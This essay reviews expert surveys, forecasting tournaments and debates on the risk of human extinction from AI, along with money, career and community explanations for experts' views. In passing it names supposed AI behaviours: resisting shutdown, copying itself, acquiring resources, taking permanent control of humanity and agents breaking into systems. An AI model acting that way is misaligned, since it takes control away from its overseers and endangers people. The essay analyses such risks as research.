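Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that asking people for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity. It also connected the survey with effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as an existential threat. The question about five outcomes partly answers the objection about framing, because it asks about an extremely good future as well as an extremely bad one. Respondents still gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 5%.

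Some respondents may also write "5%" when they mean something far smaller, as the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment with odds and examples of rare events suggests. Grace replies that someone who thought the chance was one in a million would be more likely to round it to 0% or 1% than to 5%. She adds that if the high figures were just a slip, people should lower their estimates as they think more, but researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher figures. Both replies are sensible, but asking a random half of the researchers for odds, with the same examples, would settle the matter.

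The answers about timing give further reason to distrust the exact numbers. In the 2016 survey, the median respondent expected an even chance by 2061 of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the 2024 survey, that date was 2042. But other respondents in 2024 answered a similar question about when all occupations could be automated, and their median was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain. The 2023 survey had a similar gap, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked in *AI Impacts Survey* whether the respondents really expected people to build such machines and then leave them almost unused for generations.

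The philosopher Émile Torres, quoted in BreezyScroll, says that such polls "don't have a good track record" of predicting progress in AI. Publishing a machine learning paper doesn't show that someone is good at forecasting. Grace largely agrees. She calls the figures rough estimates and points out that when answers differ so widely, most respondents must be fairly inaccurate. She thinks the survey is useful because people used to assume that nobody who worked in AI was worried. The survey refutes that assumption even if all its forecasts are bad.

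*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the general wording. The paper warns that the answers are not independent judgements, since the models have probably learned from published polls of experts. The answers therefore don't provide independent support for the 2024 median, and adding them to the surveys would count the same researchers twice.

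### Newer panels on catastrophe

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which puts new questions to the same people every few weeks or months. This lets the institute check many of their shorter-term forecasts. The panel has a broader range of experts than the AI Impacts surveys. In *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts who answered included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks. Superforecasters and members of the public answered the same questions.

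In the spring of 2026 the institute asked about a catastrophe that AI directly causes and that kills more than 10% of the world's population, as it explains in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median answers appear in Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article:

| By the end of | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 2050 | 2% | 0.88% |
| 2100 | 5% | 2.4% |

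The experts' 5% and the 5% in the 2023 AI Impacts survey are estimates for different outcomes. The panel was asked about the death of 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people, which could happen without extinction. AI could also permanently take control of humanity without killing anybody, which would count in the AI Impacts survey but not in the panel's. The panel's question covers only the period up to 2100, while the general wording of the AI Impacts question has no end date.

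Even so, the panel provides some check on the earlier results. A broader group, asked about deaths by specific dates, still estimated a risk of several percent this century. The superforecasters' estimate was about half that, but more than twice the 1% in Cheney's doctrine. When the institute told both groups to assume rapid progress in AI, their estimates roughly doubled.

Later AGI timelines do not explain why the superforecasters are less worried than the experts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports an earlier set of questions, gives the superforecasters' median date for AGI as 2047, three years before the experts'. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. This supports Dafoe and Russell's objection to Etzioni's poll.

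Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that, across all the questions, roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. The panel therefore doesn't divide neatly into people who are sure of disaster and people who are sure of safety.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a much more alarming result. It surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% if business continued as usual. But an outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and some hurricanes have cost more than $100 billion. An expert could therefore expect several such catastrophes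 and still consider extinction by AI almost impossible.

### How many endorse each claim

The mildest claim, that the risk deserves research, has majority support. In 2016 just under half of AI Impacts' respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that 68% of machine-learning researchers in a separate survey wanted this, as did 69% of AI Impacts' respondents in 2022 and 72% in 2024. Some of this support comes from people who don't fear extinction, since the 2021 survey defined safety broadly, to include making systems more robust and trustworthy.

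No survey has asked a large sample of researchers whether the risk belongs beside pandemics and nuclear war. The nearest evidence comes from the 2024 survey, in which respondents rated how much concern various scenarios for the next thirty years deserved. Forty-six percent thought that a very powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83% for false information such as deepfakes.

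In another survey of researchers, with more than 4,000 respondents, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. The response rate was 4%, so the survey is at least as vulnerable to self-selection as the AI Impacts surveys. Its result is compatible with theirs, since researchers can worry about existential risk without it being their main concern.

How many experts count as worried depends on the probability chosen as the threshold. In 2023, at least half of the respondents gave a 5% or higher chance of extinction or something similarly bad. By the end of 2024, about half gave 10% or more, and about a quarter gave 25% or more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that 68% of the 2023 respondents considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a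 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

Researchers were evenly split on slowing down in 2024, when AI Impacts asked them what global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic over the next five years. Thirty-four percent chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one, including 9% who wanted it much slower, up from 5% in 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The surveys asked different questions, so comparing them doesn't show how far opinion has moved. But a large minority already wanted a slower pace in 2024, before AI agents had broken into anyone's systems, and that group may now be a majority.

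## What separates worried from unworried experts: interviews, tournaments and structured debates

Surveys can show how many researchers are worried, but not why others aren't. Since 2022, several studies have investigated the disagreement by interviewing AI researchers, paying people on both sides to argue with each other, and comparing what worried and unworried experts know. These studies mostly address three possible explanations. Unworried experts may not know the arguments. The two sides may expect different things from AI over the next few years. Or they may start from different assumptions about how the world changes, which affect how they interpret any argument or news.

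### Vael Gates's interviews

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of their field. Gates's *Interviews* reports that 92 of them were randomly selected from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and that outsiders recommended the other five. According to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, which released the first 11 conversations, Gates cold-emailed the interviewees, paid them, and talked to each on Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes. They heard the standard arguments for existential risk and gave their reactions.

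About three quarters expected people to build something like AGI eventually. They were split on whether a highly intelligent system would fail to do what its designers intended, and on whether it would have reasons to stop people from switching it off. Those who rejected these arguments often gave one of the following reasons:

- Developers will solve alignment in the ordinary course of improving AI.
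- People's goals conflict too, and society copes.
- Developers will test a system and fix its faults before they release it.
- Nobody would give a powerful system an objective that made it dangerous.
- People or other AI systems will supervise it.

Some interviewees were simply more worried about people misusing AI.

Most of these objections are predictions about developers. A researcher who expects testing to catch the faults accepts that there may be dangerous ones, and is relying on companies to be careful, much as LeCun does. Learning more about the theory might not change that researcher's mind, because the theory doesn't cover how careful companies will be.

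When Gates contacted the interviewees again five to six months later, 51% said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This suggests, though only weakly, that many researchers had not thought the subject through. People may exaggerate the effect to please an interviewer, a lasting effect need not mean more worry, and there was no comparison group. The study also took place before ChatGPT existed.

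### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much longer exchange, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants specialized in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or other dangers, and most of the rest were superforecasters. They forecast and debated these dangers, with rewards for persuasive arguments. The organizers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

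Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the median forecasts for AI:

| By 2100, because of AI | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' figure for extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Specialists also gave higher figures for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, though the gap was smaller. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* puts the median for extinction from all causes at 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. Part of the gap over AI may therefore arise because people who study any danger tend to rate it higher than generalists do.

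Karger et al. (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, report that the debate produced "minimal" convergence and ask why rational people with a reason to persuade each other still disagreed after exchanging millions of words.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people may search for evidence that confirms what they already think, and may do so more freely when nobody can check their forecast for decades. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated how worried the other participants were.

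The pattern in the forecasts could also reflect a consistent view of the risk, since someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only after it surpasses people should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. It is harder to explain in this way why the most worried people seem to have misjudged how widely others shared their view.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By September 2025 the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of them were about AI systems' results on tests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned in 2022 to what actually happened:

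| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The median superforecaster had expected AI to win an Olympiad gold in 2035, and the median expert in 2030.

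The specialists may have come closer on AI because they expect rapid progress in general, which would make their accuracy a weaker reason to trust them about extinction. The same check found that both groups had been too optimistic about green technology, the specialists more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the specialists $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the specialists 600,000.

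Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their estimate of existential risk, and the most accurate quarter of forecasters was not consistently more or less worried than the others.

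However, only a few of the questions were about AI, so this is a weak test of who understands it. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability of that at 1% and the experts at 9%.

### Eight weeks of argument

Critics thought the tournament ended in stalemate because it covered dozens of subjects and many participants had never encountered the case for AI risk before. Scott Alexander doubted that even a smart person could absorb that case in a few months of discussion while answering so many other questions. The institute therefore ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree, in April and May 2023.

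The institute recruited 22 people. Eleven had put the risk of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasoning well; nine of these were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the risk above 10%. It found this second group partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

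The skeptical group read a long series of essays on why AI might make this the most important century in history, and most of its members questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each of them had a call with somebody from the other side, tried to summarize that person's view, and looked for evidence that would change it. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

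An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion. This definition is narrower than the usual one, because it would not include an AI that took permanent control but left a large population alive. These were the estimates for 2100:

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
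|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the small change in the concerned group had little to do with the skeptics' arguments. Six members lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one said they had learned something relevant about the past, which was how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

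Rosenberg and colleagues consider this moderate evidence that the disagreement does not come from misunderstanding, since members of each group could summarize the other side's arguments well. But the institute had chosen people who strongly disagreed, and its skeptics had already spent four months in the tournament without becoming worried, so people who are easily persuaded by the arguments would not have been among them. The study shows that some informed people remain unpersuaded, but not how common they are.

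Such small changes in belief are not unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scientists about similar projects in other fields. Only about 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, while 41% said it was complicated.

"Skeptic" also misdescribes many people in that group. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and a commenter on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, who claimed to have been one of the eleven, said the group broadly agreed that AI risk was a serious and neglected problem. People with that view endorse the concern, even though their probability estimates are low. Another member thought a 1% chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance, which is close to Cheney's rule.

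### The search for cruxes

The participants' main task was to find cruxes that real-world events would settle by 2030. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, turned 33 of them into questions for quick forecasts, and studied four in depth. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how worried they would be if it happened.

Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of an informative crux. Suppose someone who puts the risk at 25% thinks there is a 20% chance of some reassuring event. If it happened, they would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and if it did not, they would raise it to 29.7%. The two possible estimates must average out to the present one:

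20% × 6.2% + 80% × 29.7% = 25%

One of the best cruxes for both groups was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A positive finding would worry the skeptical group, who wanted to see demonstrations of dangerous abilities, not just arguments. If nobody found such abilities after years of progress, the concerned group would become a little less worried.

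Even so, the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only about 5%. Other popular subjects, such as AI's effect on the economy in the next few years, were expected to narrow it less.

There is an arithmetical reason why the figure is so small. Suppose both sides agree that an event has a 20% chance, and that the more worried person will stay more worried whatever happens. Then:

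gap now = 20% × gap if it happens + 80% × gap if it does not

Two people can expect a piece of news to bring them closer only if they disagree about how likely it is. If they agree, and one outcome would narrow the gap between them, the other would widen it, so the expected gap is the same as the gap today. In the tournament, the two sides had often agreed about the near future of AI.

The 5% is also an average over both outcomes of a single question, so a dramatic discovery could move people much further, and several related discoveries further still. The result is good evidence that these people's different estimates for 2100 did not come mainly from different forecasts for 2030, but events before 2030 could still change their minds in ways they did not foresee.

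The two groups would also learn most from different questions. For the concerned group, these were mostly about progress in alignment research, so a breakthrough there could reassure them but matter little to the skeptics. For the skeptical group, they were about lethal technologies and AI systems that harmfully seek power.

### Longer time spans and different worldviews

The groups disagreed less about whether powerful AI would arrive than about what would happen next. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* and the full report give these medians:

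| Question | Skeptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses people's cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

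The skeptical group expected AI to beat people at nearly all mental work this century, but thought people would stay in charge for about another 350 years. The concerned group did not expect such a delay. Some skeptics argued that a system would also need strong physical abilities to do great harm, and that there would be a "long tail" of tasks that only people could do.

The similar answers for the next 1,000 years suggest that the skeptical group saw the danger as slower rather than absent. But that question covered a wider range of outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. Some of the agreement may come from this broader definition rather than the longer period. The figures are also very rough guesses, since nobody has a record of forecasting 1,000 years ahead.

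Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to different worldviews. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that large mammals died out on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Both precedents are real, but the groups disagree about which one AI resembles.

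The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. A reader who commented on the institute's summary asked whether the group reasons this way about everything or only about AI, which would look like special pleading. Another pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to argue for it, while their opponents can point to the historical record. A preference for long arguments may therefore result from the position rather than cause it.

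People who reason in the same way can reach different estimates depending on which outcome they treat as the default, because a long list of conditions makes the outcome that requires them look unlikely. If disaster requires five things to go wrong, each with an 80% chance, multiplying them as Carlsmith does gives a 33% chance of disaster. If survival instead requires five things to go right, each with an 80% chance, the chance of survival is 33% and the chance of disaster is 67%. According to one of the comments, the concerned group summarized its own position in the second way, saying that avoiding extinction "requires many things to go right".

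### Field's survey and the case for ignorance

In his survey of 111 experts, published in 2025, Field puts much more weight on ignorance. He used a language model to extract objections from 42 of Vael Gates's interviews, then turned the most common ones into nine statements that participants rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

Field found that the answers fell into two clusters. In the "controllable tool" cluster, people who thought AI would have no goals of its own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always switch off a badly behaved system, and they wanted AGI sooner. In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, people expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

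These are tendencies rather than two separate camps. Since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, many people who saw AI as a tool must have agreed too. Field's diagram links two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so some of the linked beliefs are only weakly related.

Field's argument that ignorance lowers concern rests on a correlation between knowing little about safety research and worrying little. Among experts familiar with scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

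The figures support his case only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23. Squaring it gives 0.05, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. With about 111 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.40 to −0.04.

The few safety researchers in the sample, most of them from the fellowship that funded the study, may account for much of this result. Their average ratings for all nine statements are multiples of one-seventh, such as 1.57 and 4.71, so probably only seven of them rated the statements. They averaged 1.57 on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics.

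The effect of such a small group can be estimated. If a share p of the sample differs from everyone else by a on one scale and by b on the other, that difference alone produces a correlation of:

r = p × (1 − p) × a × b / (spread of the first scale × spread of the second)

Suppose that safety researchers were 8% of respondents and scored two points higher on familiarity than the others, and that familiarity scores had a standard deviation of 1.3. Safety researchers rated the statement about 1.7 points lower, and the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.19. Together, these figures give a correlation of about −0.16, more than half the size of the one Field reports. The familiarity figures are hypothetical, but the example shows how seven people who know the theory because it is their job could make it look as though knowledge causes concern. A correlation among the academics alone would be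 a better test.

Ignorance of instrumental convergence was also less common than Field's abstract suggests, because its 21% figure is the share who knew the theory well or fairly well. Fifty-one percent agreed that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what the theory predicts, so some people evidently accept the idea without recognizing its name.

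Field also tested whether information changes minds. He randomly assigned participants to read a short excerpt from Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", or *Situational Awareness*, a dramatic forecast of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. A comparison group read a news article about AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Participants liked Russell's text best, but none of the readings had a statistically significant effect on their beliefs.

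This counts against the idea that people are unworried simply because they haven't heard the argument, though not decisively. Only 87 people got past the reading stage, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Participants also read for less than five minutes, which is very different from knowing a field.

### Which explanations survive

Ignorance may explain why some researchers have no settled view. Vael Gates's interviewees often said that an hour's conversation had affected them, and most of the academics in Field's study did not know the basic terms. But ignorance can't explain why people who spent 80 hours on the subject then put the risk at 0.12%. AI Impacts found that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave much the same estimates as those who had thought little about it. Teaching the arguments more widely would probably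 produce better-informed skeptics as well as more endorsers.

Different forecasts for the next few years explain even less of the disagreement among well-informed people. Longer-term forecasts explain much more, especially forecasts of how quickly AI will become far more capable than people, how often it will develop dangerous goals, and how well society will respond. Koçak and colleagues likewise found that podcast guests disagreed mainly about causes and predictions, not morality. There is little evidence yet about the distant future, so people have to rely on assumptions about which precedents matter and how far to trust a long argument.

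Different starting assumptions can keep reasonable people in disagreement for a long time. Suppose one person starts at 0.1% and another at 25%, and both see evidence that is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it is not. Each should multiply their odds by ten. The first person's odds go from 1:999 to 10:999, or about 1%, while the second's go from 1:3 to 10:3, or about 77%. The gap between them grows from 25 percentage points to 76, even though they interpreted the evidence in the same way. To reach 25%, the first person would need evidence that is 333 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not.

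People could converge faster by treating each other's opinions as evidence, as Hinton did when he lowered his public estimate. Participants in the adversarial collaboration mostly did not do this with their opponents, but they expected to do it with their peers. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think a trusted colleague's change of mind would probably matter because it signals new information, rather than because people want to fit in, but their study could not distinguish between these explanations.

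## Social explanations: money, careers, communities and reputation

People can also fear AI, or dismiss that fear, for reasons that have little to do with evidence. Some critics attribute the endorsers' concern to company profits and a well-funded movement that spreads the worry, while others attribute the skeptics' doubts to salaries, pride in a life's work and fear of ridicule. Each explanation implies that some people would be worried and others would not, so the known views of prominent people provide a rough test.

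### Money and regulation

The head of an AI company might gain in two ways by warning of extinction. Investors may conclude that a product dangerous enough to end civilization must be very powerful. Frightened governments may also require licences and safety tests that are too expensive for smaller competitors.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the accusation about regulation in a June 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", using the economist Bruce Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers. Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers supported them because they sold more when legal shops were shut. Andreessen thought some AI executives were bootleggers who would profit from rules against start-ups and freely released models. That October, Andrew Ng made a similar charge, and LeCun accused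 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of trying to capture regulators. Hassabis rejected the accusation.

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that treating AGI as a safety problem also lets companies call themselves "AI safety" organisations while they make unsafe products and avoid responsibility for them, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their work.

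If executives warn of danger in order to get rules that hurt competitors, they should support such rules and oppose ones that fall mainly on themselves. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, was a partial test of this. The bill, which the governor vetoed, would have required companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model to adopt a safety plan and test for catastrophic dangers. OpenAI opposed it, 15 months after Altman had asked senators to require licences, and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. That fits the suspicion that OpenAI wanted regulation only on its own terms. But Anthropic, after asking for changes, judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Musk supported it. The bill would have burdened their companies and spared smaller ones, so their support is hard to explain as an attempt to shut out competitors.

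The timing of the first warnings also counts against a purely commercial explanation. Shane Legg gave his estimate of the risk in 2011, and Altman wrote about it before OpenAI existed. Torres, a severe critic of these companies, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the profit motive is at most half of the explanation for them. In Torres's account, Hassabis and Legg founded DeepMind because they already believed that superintelligence would lead either to utopia or to disaster, and Google later saw a way to make money from it. Commercial motives may still have shaped the warnings without creating the belief, because an executive who believes in the danger can choose when to mention it and which rules to ask for.

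The charge is harder to apply to academics who sell no AI products. When Ng made his accusation, Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, and that this did not fit a conspiracy by large technology companies. Leaving was probably not a great sacrifice for a wealthy man of 75, but it meant he was no longer advertising his employer's products. Bengio and Russell are professors, though they have some financial interest in the subject, because donors worried about existential risk have supported Russell's research centre at Berkeley and LawZero, the non-profit laboratory that Bengio launched in 2025. But Bengio was already famous and well funded when he began to warn people, so he did not need the subject to pay for his research.

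The opposite accusation is that people who earn their living from AI have a reason not to see the danger. The novelist Upton Sinclair complained in 1935 that it is hard to make a man understand something if his salary depends on his not understanding it. People who do see the danger can also have a financial reason to keep quiet. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, left in 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would handle AGI responsibly. He refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists revealed them.

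Several people who profit from AI dismiss the risk. Andreessen invests in AI start-ups. Jensen Huang, who has played down talk of doom, runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that other companies use to train their models. LeCun worked for Meta in 2023 and now has his own company. But Gebru, who lost her job at Google in a dispute over the "stochastic parrots" paper, also rejects the existential-risk argument, and she has no AI product to protect. Mitchell and Thorstad don't depend on AI sales either.

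Some people with money at stake warn about AI and others reassure, so the profit motive alone predicts very little. A more precise explanation depends on how each company makes its money. A leading company that sells access to its own models may gain from strict rules, while a chip maker, an investor in start-ups or a company that gives its models away may lose. This fits the positions of OpenAI, Nvidia, Andreessen and Meta in 2023 quite well, but not that of Emad Mostaque, who signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement even though his company, Stability AI, had become famous for giving away an image generator.

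### Careers and a life's work

Bengio suspects that attachment to his own work kept him from taking the danger seriously, and that the same may be true of other researchers. In May 2023 the BBC ran a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio later wrote that he had never said this. He had said that the subject is emotionally challenging for people who have built a career and an identity around bringing something good to society. In an interview for TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, he compared the experience to believing you have acted well all your life and then learning you have been building a bomb.

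He says he avoided the conclusion for several years. He read a draft of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and understood the argument about losing control, but he did not absorb what it meant for his own career. He was glad that some people studied AI safety, and he kept trying to get neural networks to reason deliberately. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its mistakes, which suggested that something was still missing. But he had spent more than two years on a method that might supply the missing part, so accepting the danger meant accepting that his own research might add to it.

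He argues that people want to think of themselves as good, so they tend to push painful thoughts away or take comfort in reassuring arguments. If this is a major cause of skepticism, the people most invested in building AI should be the slowest to worry, and people with nothing invested should worry more readily. This fits Hinton, who spoke out at the end of his career, and LeCun, who is still building AI and remains unworried. But the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had no careers in AI to defend, and they put the risk of extinction far lower than the AI experts did. Some of those experts may have been invested in the opposite view, since people who study a danger for a living have a reason to believe it is real.

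Bengio's earlier lack of concern also has a simpler explanation. Besides expecting human-level AI to be far off, he believed that the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to threaten anybody, and that it was hard to design safeguards for machines of an unknown kind. A person who believed all that could reasonably leave the subject to others without any self-deception. We can't tell from his account how much of his calm came from these beliefs and how much from a wish to keep them. He says he never thought to ask whether some knowledge might be dangerous, which is one sign that he was avoiding the subject.

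Bengio doesn't exempt himself or other endorsers from such biases. He thinks that people who are certain of doom are no more open-minded than people who mock the idea as science fiction. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry". That wish gives him a motive to reject his own conclusion, but a scientist known around the world for a warning may also be embarrassed to withdraw it.

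*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) compares doubt about AI risk with other kinds of scientific skepticism, analyses its root causes, and suggests interventions that might reduce it among AI researchers. Its keywords include "AI Risk Denialism". Explaining why people are skeptical is useful only after someone has shown that they are wrong, because before then it lets endorsers dismiss an objection without answering it.

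### Fear of ridicule

Researchers who are privately worried may keep quiet because they don't want to look unscientific. In April 2023, David Krueger, who suggested the wording of the extinction statement, wrote a comment for New Scientist asking why more experts were not speaking up. *Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023) begins with a White House press conference at which a reporter asked whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill everyone. The press secretary could not help laughing.

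The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained in 1978 how such silence can end suddenly. In a group of ten worried researchers, the first might speak whatever the others do, the second once one other person has spoken, the third once two others have, and so on. If the first one speaks, all ten will follow. But if the second researcher needs to hear from two people instead of one, nobody joins the first, although the group is just as worried. If the first speaker is so eminent that the others count that one voice as two, all ten will speak.

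Under this model, public endorsements can multiply without much change in private opinion. Survey results give it some support, since the median probability that AI Impacts' respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome did not change between 2016 and 2023. Meanwhile, Scott Alexander could name about a dozen worried researchers in 2015, and more than 100 professors of AI publicly signed the extinction statement in 2023. Alexander's list was not meant to be complete, and a steady median can hide changes among the most worried people. Hinton and Bengio also say that they changed their minds. But many of the 2023 signatories had probably been worried for some time and spoke up once others were doing so too.

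Fear of disapproval can discourage critics too. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who study the social effects of technology at the research institute Data & Society, edited a 2024 issue of the journal First Monday about power in the AI industry. Metcalf told Hendrix that the contributors had struggled to publish their papers elsewhere, and that earlier reviewers had objected to talk of power or found the papers too negative about the community. Rejected authors are not neutral judges of reviewers' reasons, and the same caution applies to researchers who say that ridicule keeps their colleagues silent.

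Disapproval may also lead people to hide their connections. Shazeda Ahmed, another contributor, told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen people on web forums advise each other not to mention a project's connection to effective altruism. If that is common, an outsider counting endorsements may mistake members of one network for unconnected experts.

### The AI safety community

Ahmed, an information scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, studied that network with four colleagues. They call it an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in the First Monday issue, they trace it to overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk. The study examines four activities that hold the community together:

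- Web forums and career advisers draw people in and help them find jobs.
- Forecasters produce estimates of when AGI will arrive and what it will do.
- Researchers publish work on how to make AI safe.
- Prize competitions reward people for working on problems the community cares about.

Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with an imaginary computer science student who wants to use her skills ethically. She joins a student group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, takes a job building language models, and reads safety papers from the same forums in her spare time. Then she realizes that the community that shaped her career also influences journalists and governments. She has found friends, work and a purpose in that community, and she would risk losing them by changing her mind.

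Money helped the community grow. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to longtermist causes through his FTX Future Fund, which closed when his company went bankrupt later that year. Ahmed told Hendrix that some of its grants bought computer science professors a term free of teaching, and that some recipients took the money without looking into the ideas behind it. At events, she has also met people wearing effective altruism merchandise who said they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. According to UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, philanthropic money also places journalists in major newsrooms, and about a fifth of the people on recent editions of TIME's list of the most influential people in AI came from the AI safety field. Ahmed worries that readers will take their views for a consensus.

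If belonging to a community produces concern about AI risk, worried experts should be concentrated inside that community. AI safety researchers mostly work apart from researchers in AI ethics, which studies present harms such as discrimination. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mapped co-authorship and found that about 83% of the links joined people in the same field. If two fields of equal size chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50%. But specialists in any subject tend to write with each other, so this separation doesn't prove that either group's opinions come from its friendships.

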